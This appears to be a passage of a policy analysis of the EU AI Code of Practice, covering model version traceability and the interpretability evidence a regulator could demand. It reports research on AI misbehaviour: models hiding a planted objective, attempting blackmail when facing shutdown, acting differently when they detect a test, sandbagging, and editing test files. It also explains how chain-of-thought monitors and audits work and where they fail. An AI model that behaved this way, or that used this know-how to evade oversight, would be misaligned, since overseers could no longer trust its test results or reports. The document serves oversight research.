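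They examined nine developers that sell access to their own models through an API, the interface by which other software uses a model. Their scorecard had 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs and the link between evaluations and released versions. They answered the questions using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Cohere scored 22, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions did not apply to it.

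The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What the researchers looked for | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version or date identifiers in the API | 9 |
| Published safety figures | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Terms of service that permit independent benchmarking | 3 |
| An evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A public way to match the model in use to its evaluation | 0 |

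OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, for example, ran to about forty pages and referred to the models as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API offered dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the document did not specify which of them had produced the published results. The name deepseek-chat was even less informative, because DeepSeek used it for ten successive releases over nineteen months.

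Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven hosts, companies that run other developers' models. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model, which can affect the model's answers. Replicate labelled each version with a hash, a code computed from that version's contents, and kept old versions available. Users still seem to have to trust Replicate to run the version whose hash it reports, but the practice shows that permanent and exact labels are feasible.

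The study is limited by having only one person do all the scoring. A co-author checked the evidence, but nobody independently rescored the companies. The researchers also consulted much of the material in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the rules. The results are slightly inconsistent, giving both three and four as the number of developers that document changes in the behaviour of individual versions.

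The zero in the table's last row needs careful interpretation because the paper describes that test in two ways. Its definitions require only that an outsider can trace an API response to the right evaluation, but its analysis also requires that the outsider can verify that the company is running the same model, instructions and filters that it tested. Anthropic arguably comes close to passing the easier version, since it gives its recent models fixed identifiers and stated that it had tested the final release of Claude Opus 4.7. Hardly any company could pass the harder version by publishing documents alone. The result for naming the exact version is more damning, because a company could do that in one line of text, yet only Anthropic did, and only in part.

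The study also measured what outsiders can see, whereas the AI Office can read Model Reports, request internal logs and evaluate a model directly. The Office would still have to request the right information, including which version of a model each test result covers. The form's field for proving a model's authenticity accepts a web address where the company offers the model as a service, but the same address can later lead to a different version. Measure 7.1 requires a description of the versions on the market but does not expressly require an identifier linking each version to its test results.

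Compulsory public documents have a similar problem. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reviewed the training-data summaries that the Act requires separately from the Model Report (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Based on its own reading of the Act, the lab graded most of them C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It often could not tell which models a summary covered. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. This might be legitimate if Sol was built on Luna, but the lab had no way to know whether it was.

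Abraham and Bucknall argued that current rules focus on the model and miss changes to the software around it. This criticism is only partly true of the Code, which treats versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same model and lists added tools among the reasons for updating a report. The bigger weakness is that the duty to update depends on whether a change "materially" undermines the company's own justification. The company makes that judgement first, and the AI Office may never learn of a change that the company considers minor.

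The researchers proposed more specific triggers. A large enough shift in a model's dangerous capabilities, or in how often it refuses harmful requests, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. The company would also have to log any change to the model's instructions, filters, tools or routing within a set period, whatever the change's apparent effect. This log would be the most useful addition for the AI Office, because officials could judge for themselves which changes mattered. The proposal's numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and a company could keep its model steady on the fixed prompts while the model's behaviour changed elsewhere.

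Outsiders could use secret prompts to catch that, but six of the nine developers had terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competitive use broadly enough to discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall therefore also proposed legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight. Under the Code, signatories promise not to retaliate against the evaluators they select under Measure 3.5, but this promise does not cover an independent researcher who buys API access and checks whether the model still matches its report.

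## How interpretability was treated in drafting the Code

Most of the evidence in a Model Report comes from observing the model's behaviour. Interpretability would add evidence about the computations behind that behaviour, but the word does not appear in the final Safety and Security chapter. Samwald and colleagues used "explainability" once, in a list of possible sources of risk, and "activations" once, meaning the numerical values a model's internal units take as it processes an input. They mentioned chains of thought seven times. The drafters therefore paid much more attention to a model's written reasoning than to its internal computation.

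### From a research duty to a recital

The drafters organised the Code around risks and procedures from the beginning. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of general-purpose artificial intelligence code of practice* described the November 2024 version as covering a taxonomy of systemic risks, methods for assessing them and measures to mitigate them. None of the 21 commitments in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was about interpretability or explainability.

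The December draft contained a measure on exploratory research, with a performance indicator expressed as a percentage. The chairs removed the indicator in March 2025 because it was "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning a company could reach the percentage without achieving anything useful. They kept the measure and added examples. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* called the state of the art in risk assessment "under-developed" and required signatories to advance it. A company could do so by developing better evaluation methods, studying how well existing evaluations worked, or supporting forecasts. The duty applied only where the research was necessary to assess or mitigate the risks of the company's own model, and its scale depended on the company's size. Larger companies also had to document the results in their Model Reports.

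Interpretability research would probably have counted under this measure, although no company would have had to choose it. The measure came closer than anything else in the March draft to the "commitments to research mechanistic transparency" that Hernández wanted. The final Code dropped the measure. Signatories must still include open-ended testing in their evaluations, but the aim of advancing the field now appears only in a recital, and the Model Report no longer has a separate entry for exploratory research.

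Industry opposition may help explain the change. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticised provisions as overly complex, inflexible or beyond the Act's requirements. It warned that they would draw on companies' limited resources for managing risk. The objection about exceeding the Act's requirements is weak for this measure, because the research had to help assess or mitigate risks from the company's own model.

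The March draft also required companies to give evaluators, whether staff or outsiders, "grey-box" or "white-box" access to a model's internals where a case-by-case assessment showed that they needed it. Grey-box access gives a partial view of how the model works. White-box access opens everything to inspection, including the activations and the full weights (the numbers set during training). Companies had to grant the lowest level of access that still allowed a rigorous evaluation, since wider access creates security risks.

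### Whether a code should prescribe a technique

In the discussion under her post, Hernández wrote that the March draft did not mention interpretability, even in connection with explainability or transparency. The draft's measures on risk assessment, safeguards and Model Reports do not use the word. The rule on white-box access still partly covered interpretability, because evaluators need that access to do interpretability work.

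A commenter whom she addressed as Ariel was less troubled by the omission. Ariel said that the Code was meant to be based on outcomes, so it could not prescribe interpretability, and that it mentioned evaluations mainly because the Act does. Ariel also thought that the Code probably should not prescribe interpretability, because the techniques were not yet good enough to be a mandatory way of mitigating systemic risk.

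Ariel's account of the drafters' approach is broadly right. After complaints that the security rules were too prescriptive, the chairs rewrote them in March around a security goal and let companies choose how to reach it. They also stressed that signatories could pick their own methods of post-market monitoring. The chairs chose this approach, though the Act did not require it. Article 56 allows a code to specify procedures, and the final Code is quite prescriptive in places, such as in requiring outside evaluators.

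The drafters could also have mentioned interpretability without requiring it. The final Code lists eight examples of safeguards, including techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which are still largely experimental for models of this size. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing and simulations, but no method that examines a model's internals. Adding one would have required nothing of companies and made clear to them that such work counts.

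The argument that interpretability techniques are immature is stronger, but it depends on how well the techniques work, which can change. It also applies more narrowly than Ariel's comment suggests, because a technique that is too unreliable to serve as a safeguard may still add useful evidence to an evaluation.

Hernández then cited *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay. Amodei compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan for AI. He argued that interpretability was too undeveloped for governments to mandate, and that it was not even clear what a law should require companies to do. He favoured a lighter rule under which companies would disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. He hoped this would produce a "race to the top", because companies could learn from one another and the public could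 see which were behaving more responsibly.

Amodei runs a company that any mandate would bind, so his opposition to one is unsurprising. His acceptance of compulsory disclosure is more informative. Hernández conceded more than Amodei had asked for. She agreed with Ariel that even a duty to disclose would not be very useful in an outcome-based code at that stage, but she hoped it would become useful in the near future.

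The final Code partly matches Amodei's proposal. Its definition of a model evaluation is broad enough to include interpretability work, so a company that used such work to assess a systemic risk would have to report the method and relevant results to the AI Office. Competitors, however, would see at most a published summary with "high-level descriptions", which is a poor basis for a race to the top. A company that did no interpretability work would not have to disclose that unless the AI Office asked.

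### What the final Code requires

Six passages in the final text give interpretability, or something close to it, a foothold. They differ greatly in force.

Appendix 3.4 is the firmest of the Code's provisions on interpretability. Signatories must give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", to activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought. Gradients show how small changes inside the model would alter its output, and logits are the raw scores from which it selects its next piece of text. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which leaves companies less freedom than the word's ordinary meaning would. If an outside evaluator needs activations to test whether a model is hiding a capability, a company cannot refuse merely because it prefers not to share them, though it may insist on security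 measures. The final Code also omits the March draft's rule that companies should grant the lowest sufficient level of access, which slightly strengthens the evaluator's position.

The AI Office can check compliance because the Model Report must describe the access each team received. But nobody has to use that access, so a company can comply even if it chooses evaluators who test only the model's behaviour and never examine its activations.

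Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity: their results must be as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological flaws. The glossary lists ways to demonstrate this, and Samwald and colleagues added two that were not among the March draft's examples. These are techniques that measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight, and "transparency-increasing techniques", such as reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings'".

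A company that relied on that last phrase would need evidence that the trace matched the underlying computation, and reading the trace cannot provide it. The company must achieve internal validity but may choose how to demonstrate it, so it could point to large samples and repeated runs instead. Those would not help much if the model behaved differently whenever it detected a test, and an official could reasonably ask how the company had ruled that out.

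Under Measure 7.5, a signatory must report that a model's chain of thought has become less legible if the change materially alters the wider risk landscape. Legibility matters because some safeguards depend on people or software reading the model's reasoning. The signatory must include this information even in the interim report it sends when the full Model Report is late. However, it does not have to keep the reasoning legible unless losing legibility would make the risk unacceptable under its own criteria.

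Appendix 1.3.3 lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the potential sources of systemic risk. Signatories must consider these sources when they look for risks beyond the four that the Code requires everyone to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must analyse a lack of explainability where it is relevant, but they do not have to fix it. The passage may have more effect through Measure 4.1, which requires a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty about the sources of risk. A company that cannot explain why its model behaves well in tests has a reason to leave a wider margin, though the Code does not specify by how much.

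Measure 5.1 is less demanding. It lists "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" as an example of an "emerging" safeguard. It also lists removing training data that might lead a model to write "unfaithful" reasoning. Neither was among the safeguards listed in March. Signatories must put appropriate safeguards in place, but they may choose others, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs. In practice, the measure benefits companies that already do this work, because they can present it to the AI Office as a safeguard.

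The idea of advancing the field ended up in recital (f), where it binds least. Signatories only "recognise" that the chapter should encourage them to advance the state of the art in safety and security. The recital sets no task or deadline, so the AI Office could hardly accuse anyone of breaching it. It could still help the Office in a dispute over an unclear phrase such as "adequate access", because recital (i) calls for a reading that serves the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk.

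### How a mature technique could become compulsory

A signatory could satisfy all six passages without examining its model's internals. That could change without an amendment to the Code, because several measures require companies to use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available.

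If the Code required only best practice, companies could keep a technique optional by not adopting it. According to the chairs' notes, the March draft's definition of the state of the art took account of industry consensus and guidance from the AI Office. The final definition mentions neither, so a method can belong to the state of the art before most companies accept it.

The state-of-the-art requirement applies most clearly to evaluations. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to test a model, draw out its full capabilities and check whether its safeguards work. The March draft also required the safeguards to be state of the art, whereas the final Code requires them to be "appropriate". Under Recital (a), appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art. Even so, interpretability is more likely to become compulsory for testing models than for making them safe.

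Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise deception such as a model deliberately underperforming in a test. If researchers learned to detect this from a model's activations, and independent teams confirmed that the method caught cases that behavioural tests miss, a signatory preparing a new model would have to use the method or show that another worked as well. It would also have to reassess any model already on the market if the method materially undermined its case for accepting that model's risks.

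Amending the Code would be a weaker way to make interpretability compulsory than relying on signatories' existing promise to keep up with the state of the art. The preamble to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* noted that signatories would have to sign any update to the Code, so a company could refuse such an amendment.

Recital (a) limits this promise by letting a company use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. Recital (f) also favours recognising alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A new interpretability technique would therefore become mandatory only where it revealed something the company's other methods could not.

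Enforcement could also be difficult. Article 55(1)(a) also refers to the state of the art, so the Commission could make a similar argument against a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta. But the Act refers to "standardised protocols and tools", and the company could reply that a technique known mainly from research papers is not standardised. Signatories could use the same defence against a fine.

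Companies could also object that the clause leaves them unsure what they must do. The drafters' own March principles said providers should have "a clear understanding of how to meet Measures". The glossary does not specify how many teams must confirm a result before it changes what counts as the forefront, who decides, or how long companies have to catch up. A developer with a large interpretability team could in effect set the standard for smaller rivals. After an incident, a method that had looked experimental could seem like an obvious precaution.

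This is a serious objection, but the alternative, a fixed list of techniques, would soon be out of date. The chairs acknowledged the tension and proposed to handle it by referring to sources that change over time, such as incident databases, consensus standards and AI Office guidance. Companies also bear some responsibility for the uncertainty, because they asked for less prescriptive rules, which leave more to later judgement.

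A careful company runs less risk than this suggests. A fine requires intent or negligence, so a company that reasonably judged a new technique unproven would have a good defence, and its records under Measure 10.1 would help to prove that its judgement was reasonable. The March draft would have required larger companies to explain in the Model Report itself why each evaluation was state of the art.

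The AI Office could remove much of the remaining doubt. In their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs urged it to provide continuing guidance on how to comply "in light of new developments". Companies would have fair warning if that guidance named a technique, the risk it helped to assess and the date from which the Office expected them to use it. Without such guidance, the Office would probably hesitate to rely on the clause until several leading developers had adopted the technique. By then the technique would be close to best practice, and the Code's more ambitious definition would have made little difference.

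## What interpretability could prove to a regulator in 2026

The Code would require an interpretability technique only if the technique revealed something that a company's other methods missed. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a few techniques sometimes do. Researchers can detect some specific things inside a model with good accuracy, such as signs that it is processing a harmful request. They cannot yet rule out that a model has a hidden objective, which is what a regulator would most like them to do.

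A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space, and most interpretability methods either look for these directions or change the activations along them.

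### Probes

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Its researchers collect a few thousand requests, label each one, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers. They then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. This small classifier is called a linear probe. The researchers then test it on new requests, preferably of a different kind from those they used to fit it.

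A probe that passes shows only that the activations contain enough information to separate the two groups, with a measured error rate. The model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned an irrelevant difference between the groups. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a probe for harmful requests in 2025, they had to remove formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as brackets at the end. Fitting a probe also requires labelled examples, so nobody can fit one for an objective they don't suspect.

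But probes work well for known risks. The DeepMind team trained its probes on about 4,000 requests to a version of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. The hardest test used about 3,850 other requests. Some contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data, and others were harmless but looked harmful. The probes were nearly perfect even on this test. They also take little computation to run, so a company could use one to screen every request.

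### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder does not need labels. It is a small separate network that rewrites each list of activations, *h*, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a direction, called a feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature for the current token. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "strategic manipulation".

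The resulting claim has the form "the feature labelled *manipulation* was active when the model wrote this email". It could alert an investigator to something no one had thought to test. But the label may be wrong, or the feature may stay inactive in some cases it is supposed to cover. The dictionary may also fail to match the concepts the model actually uses, which is hard to check because nobody has a list of those concepts.

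*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations generated from 3,200 directions that the researchers chose, so the true directions were known. In the more realistic setting, all four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, a score that researchers would normally find encouraging. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. On real models, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model. Those versions could still learn in their other parts, so the dictionaries may not be worthless, but a regulator cannot tell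 from the usual scores whether a dictionary is good.

The DeepMind team compared sparse autoencoders with probes on the task of spotting harmful requests. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples, while about 20 could. But those 20 did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

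Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on other tasks, where simple methods matched results that had initially looked promising. In an informal post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that the improvements disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong alternative. The two projects share some researchers, including Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so they are not fully independent.

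Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the DeepMind test showed. He argued that even a perfect dictionary of a model's features might not help a classifier handle unfamiliar requests, so the result was stronger evidence against using interpretability for that task than against sparse autoencoders. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team had based its decision on several failures and on known defects such as missing features. He added that if the technique was as good as people had hoped, good uses for it should not be so hard to find.

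Marks's point is fair, but it does little to reassure a regulator because it widens the doubt. Both sides also agreed that autoencoders can suggest hypotheses. An official could therefore treat an active feature as a reason to investigate further, but not as conclusive evidence. Where a company already knows the risk and can label examples, the official should ask for a probe.

### Circuit tracing and steering

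Probes and autoencoders describe what is present in the activations. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain how the model got from a particular input to a particular output. They take one prompt and its answer, list the features that were active, and calculate how much each contributed to features in later layers and to the answer. They then delete the weak links, which leaves a diagram called an attribution graph.

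The diagram is a hypothesis, and researchers test it by intervening on the model. In activation patching, they might run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations, then run it on "The capital of Italy is". During the second run, they replace one component's activations with those saved from the first. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the component probably helps to carry information about which country was named. The size of the shift is the component's score.

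This kind of experiment can support the claim that certain components produced a certain answer to a certain prompt, but extending the claim to other prompts takes more evidence. The result can also depend on how the researchers altered the prompt and measured the shift, and sometimes several circuits explain the same behaviour equally well. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their methods made their results impossible to compare. An official who had seen only one of the first two studies would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

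Steering changes a model's activations to see the effect on its behaviour. To make a model more honest, for example, researchers record its activations on pairs of honest and dishonest answers and calculate the average difference. They then add that difference to the activations at one layer while the model writes. They can also remove a direction instead of adding one.

Because steering is an experiment, it can support the causal claim that changing a particular direction changes a particular behaviour. But the change may put the model into a state it never reaches in ordinary use. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. A confession obtained by steering is therefore poor evidence unless other evidence confirms it.

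### Searching for a planted objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of whether these methods can expose a hidden objective. They trained a model on information that the programs scoring its answers during training had biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

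Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four teams found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers. This is good evidence that outside evaluators need more than ordinary user access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Marks himself later noted that searching the data by meaning had turned out to be a good alternative in this experiment, and he took that as a sign that people needed interpretability less than he had thought.

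Four teams is also a very small sample. If the teams had made equal attempts with the same method, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 99%.

*AuditBench*, from February 2026, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers could repeat the audit thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total. The auditing agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses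 matched the planted behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus a helper that had the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that had the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that wrote the openings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

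The three best tools need no access to a model's activations. Tools that use activations helped with the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate for that group from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points, apparently because unclear readings distracted the agent from productive questions.

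Individual cases were more encouraging. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. But two of the tools that needed no activations led to success in 15 of 16.

In another case, the autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent still failed to work out what the model was doing. Such readings are only as useful as the investigator's interpretation, and a stronger agent or a human expert might have done better. The results are a poor guide to the limits of interpretability, but they show that a company cannot assume a tool improves an audit just because it examines the model's internals. The company should run the same audit with and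 without the tool.

### Unspoken words and Anthropic's system cards

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic announced a newer method, the "Jacobian lens", in *A global workspace in language models*. The underlying study is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The lens produces a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output, now or later, even if it never outputs them.

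To build the lens, the researchers calculated how much a tiny change in the activations at one layer shifts the model's later outputs. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts, which gave one table of numbers for each layer. To produce the list, they multiplied the model's activations at a layer by that layer's table, then applied the model's own final step for choosing words. Averaging separates a general tendency to mention a concept from the peculiarities of a single prompt.

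In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. While the model was still reading, words such as "leverage", "threat", "fake" and "fictional" rose to the top of the list. The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words from the activations. The unaltered model attempted blackmail in 0 of 180 runs and the altered one in 13 of 180, or 7%. So part of the model's good behaviour seems to have depended on signs that the situation was a test.

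That helps a regulator judge whether test results predict behaviour in real use. But the 180 runs came from six prompts, all versions of one scenario, and the model still refused in most of the altered runs. The altered model is also artificial. An official relying on the result would want to see what happened when researchers removed a similar number of unrelated directions.

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model with the hidden objective from the 2025 auditing experiment. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even on neutral prompts such as a multiplication problem, and never appeared for a comparison model without the objective. The result is clear, but the researchers already knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have had to notice them among many ordinary words, such as "assistant" and "chat".

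The researchers acknowledged that the lens shows only concepts named by a single token, that some of its lists make no sense, and that well-practised behaviour may bypass the activations it reads. They declined to claim that monitoring these activations would be enough to catch a misaligned model. A company could therefore use an alarming list to justify an investigation, but a reassuring list would not prove that its model is safe.

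Anthropic has used interpretability in its system cards, the safety reports published with new models, since at least late 2025. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5 included follow-up interpretability investigations of deception by omission. In one case, a tester gave the model fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had released unsafe models, and the model did not mention them. From the model's behaviour alone, this looked like a cover-up. When Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens, the list contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had classified the results as an attempt to manipulate it. Interpretability helped here to choose between two explanations of the same behaviour, which may be its most practical use at present.

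In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still wrote cautiously that it had "experimented with" sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It used the techniques more systematically for Claude Mythos Preview that spring. According to the third-party notes *White-Box Interpretability*, it trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and labelled features such as "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". Related notes, *Section 4b*, describe an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged them using features for deception and similar concepts.

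The Opus 4.7 card treated this kind of analysis as an established part of the assessment. In June 2026, the Claude Mythos 5 card reported internal signs that the model represented some of its reckless actions as transgressions while taking them.

When one leading developer uses a method on model after model, it becomes easier to describe that method as part of the state of the art. But regular use does not show that the method is accurate, and the autoencoder studies give reasons for caution. Anthropic chose the features, ran the tests and selected the examples, and outsiders cannot repeat the work without access to Claude's activations. For Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, the AI Office could ask how often each alarming feature is active in transcripts where nothing is wrong. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the feature distinguishes bad behaviour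 from ordinary work.

### Reading the chain of thought instead

A cheaper option for companies is to read the model's chain of thought. A person or another model can do this without special tools or access to activations. If a coding agent writes in plain English that it will edit the test file because it cannot fix the bug, a monitor can catch the problem.

This written reasoning is most useful when it is incriminating. Reasoning that looks innocent proves less, because it may not match the model's computation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent failures, lists this mismatch among the failures of transparency.

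In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71% of unaltered runs, so anyone reading the text would have learned of the problem without interpretability tools. Opus 4.6's text was less informative. Zvi Mowshowitz's (thezvi) blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish a test from real use even when it did not say so. Counting written mentions of testing would therefore have underestimated how often the model recognized a test.

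Reading a model's reasoning can also become less reliable from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can detect a model's relevant behaviour, especially misbehaviour, by reading its reasoning. So a company cannot rely on an older model's monitorability figure to argue that reading a new model's reasoning keeps a risk acceptable.

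A regulator can ask for a new measurement without settling what the model's written reasoning represents. The company, or preferably an outside evaluator, collects runs in which misbehavior has been confirmed from the logs and mixes them with harmless runs. A monitor then tries to identify the misbehaving runs from the written reasoning alone. The AI Office could compare the share it catches, and the share of harmless runs it wrongly flags, across versions. If a probe on the activations caught cases that this monitor missed, the company would also have evidence that interpretability was worth the extra cost.

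### The call for auditing guidelines

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues argued that interpretability needs agreed rules for checking its claims. Peer review had not prevented the two contradictory explanations, and people in fields such as medicine could not tell which findings to trust. The researchers listed some common errors and a check for each:

- **A method may produce convincing explanations of anything.** The auditor should run it on a random or scrambled model and confirm that it stops working.
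- **A finding may be only a correlation.** The auditor should change the relevant part of the model and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.
- **Researchers may show only their best examples.** The auditor should evaluate a random sample or the full data and report the failures.
- **An explanation may fail outside the original data.** The auditor should test it on new kinds of input.

Several of the studies above would do fairly well on these checks. Korznikov et al. essentially apply the first check to sparse autoencoders, and the blackmail experiment includes the second. A handful of striking transcripts in a system card would fail the third.

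Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and from which guidelines would gradually emerge. They also proposed a tool to track the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. They warned that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on the guidelines before people had tested them in practice.

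The proposal suits open models, whose activations anyone can study. It would work less well for the models that most concern the AI Office, because only the developer and its chosen evaluators can look inside them. A regulator could still use the checks now and require the company to show the results. In time, agreed guidelines would weaken the defence that an interpretability method is not yet one of the "standardised protocols" Article 55 refers to.

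### A test with planted behaviours

A regulator who cannot judge an interpretability technique directly can still test whether it finds hidden behaviours in a model. An independent body would train a different hidden behaviour into each of several copies of a company's model and include other copies with no planted behaviour. Auditors would receive all the copies without knowing which was which. Before the test, everyone would agree on what counts as a correct answer and how many guesses the auditors may make.

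Suppose the auditors find 18 of 20 planted behaviours. The observed detection rate is 90%, but with so few cases, the standard exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The method might therefore miss almost a third of such behaviours or hardly any.

If the regulator wants to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, it needs more cases. A method that finds exactly 90% of behaviours has a 0.9 chance of finding any one of them, and a 0.9ⁿ chance of finding all *n*. The regulator needs the smallest *n* for which that chance is no more than 5%:

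- With 28 cases, 0.9²⁸ is about 5.2%, which is slightly too high.
- With 29 cases, 0.9²⁹ is about 4.7%, which is low enough.

A company would therefore have to find 29 out of 29. By the same reasoning, it would need 46 cases if the rules allowed one miss and 61 if they allowed two.

A method with a true detection rate of 99% would still have about a one-in-four chance of failing the 29-case test, because a single miss is enough to fail. It would pass the 46-case test, which permits one miss, about 92% of the time. The larger test costs more to run but is less likely to fail a good method, so a company confident in its tools should prefer it.

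Copies without planted behaviours are just as important, since an auditor who flagged every model would never miss a planted behaviour. By the same arithmetic, 29 clean copies without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is no more than 10%. Even a 10% rate may be too high. If 10 of 1,000 models had a hidden objective, a method that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would flag 9 bad models and 99 good ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Each alarm would need a follow-up investigation before a regulator could act on it.

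The cases must also differ from one another. Planting the same flattery in 29 copies of a model would show only that the auditors can find flattery. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 distinct behaviours, so it could not supply 29 independent cases by itself. Its tools would not have come close to passing either. The best one found 58% of behaviours overall and 87% in its most favourable group, even with ten guesses per audit.

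The harder problem is that nobody plants the objectives that regulators worry about most. A confidence interval applies only to cases like those in the test, and a natural objective may be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues pointed out that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. An objective that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training might be spread much more widely. In their results, the average success rate across tools depended heavily on how the model had been trained, ranging from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. A company that chose the easiest kind of training for its test instead of the hardest could more than double its score without improving its tools.

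Gurnee and colleagues tested a more natural case, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to misbehave in ways nobody had directly trained. On ordinary coding requests, their lens produced words such as "secretly" and "trick", which it hardly ever produced for a normal model. But the researchers had first trained the model on synthetic documents about cheating, and the words already appeared after that step, before the model had practised cheating. The lens may have detected the documents' influence at least as much as the later misbehaviour.

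A regulator could reduce the problem by having the outside body vary how it plants the behaviours and keep its methods secret from the company. It could also include in the test faults that developers discovered by accident in earlier models. These are real cases, but there are few of them, and they are limited to faults that somebody managed to find.

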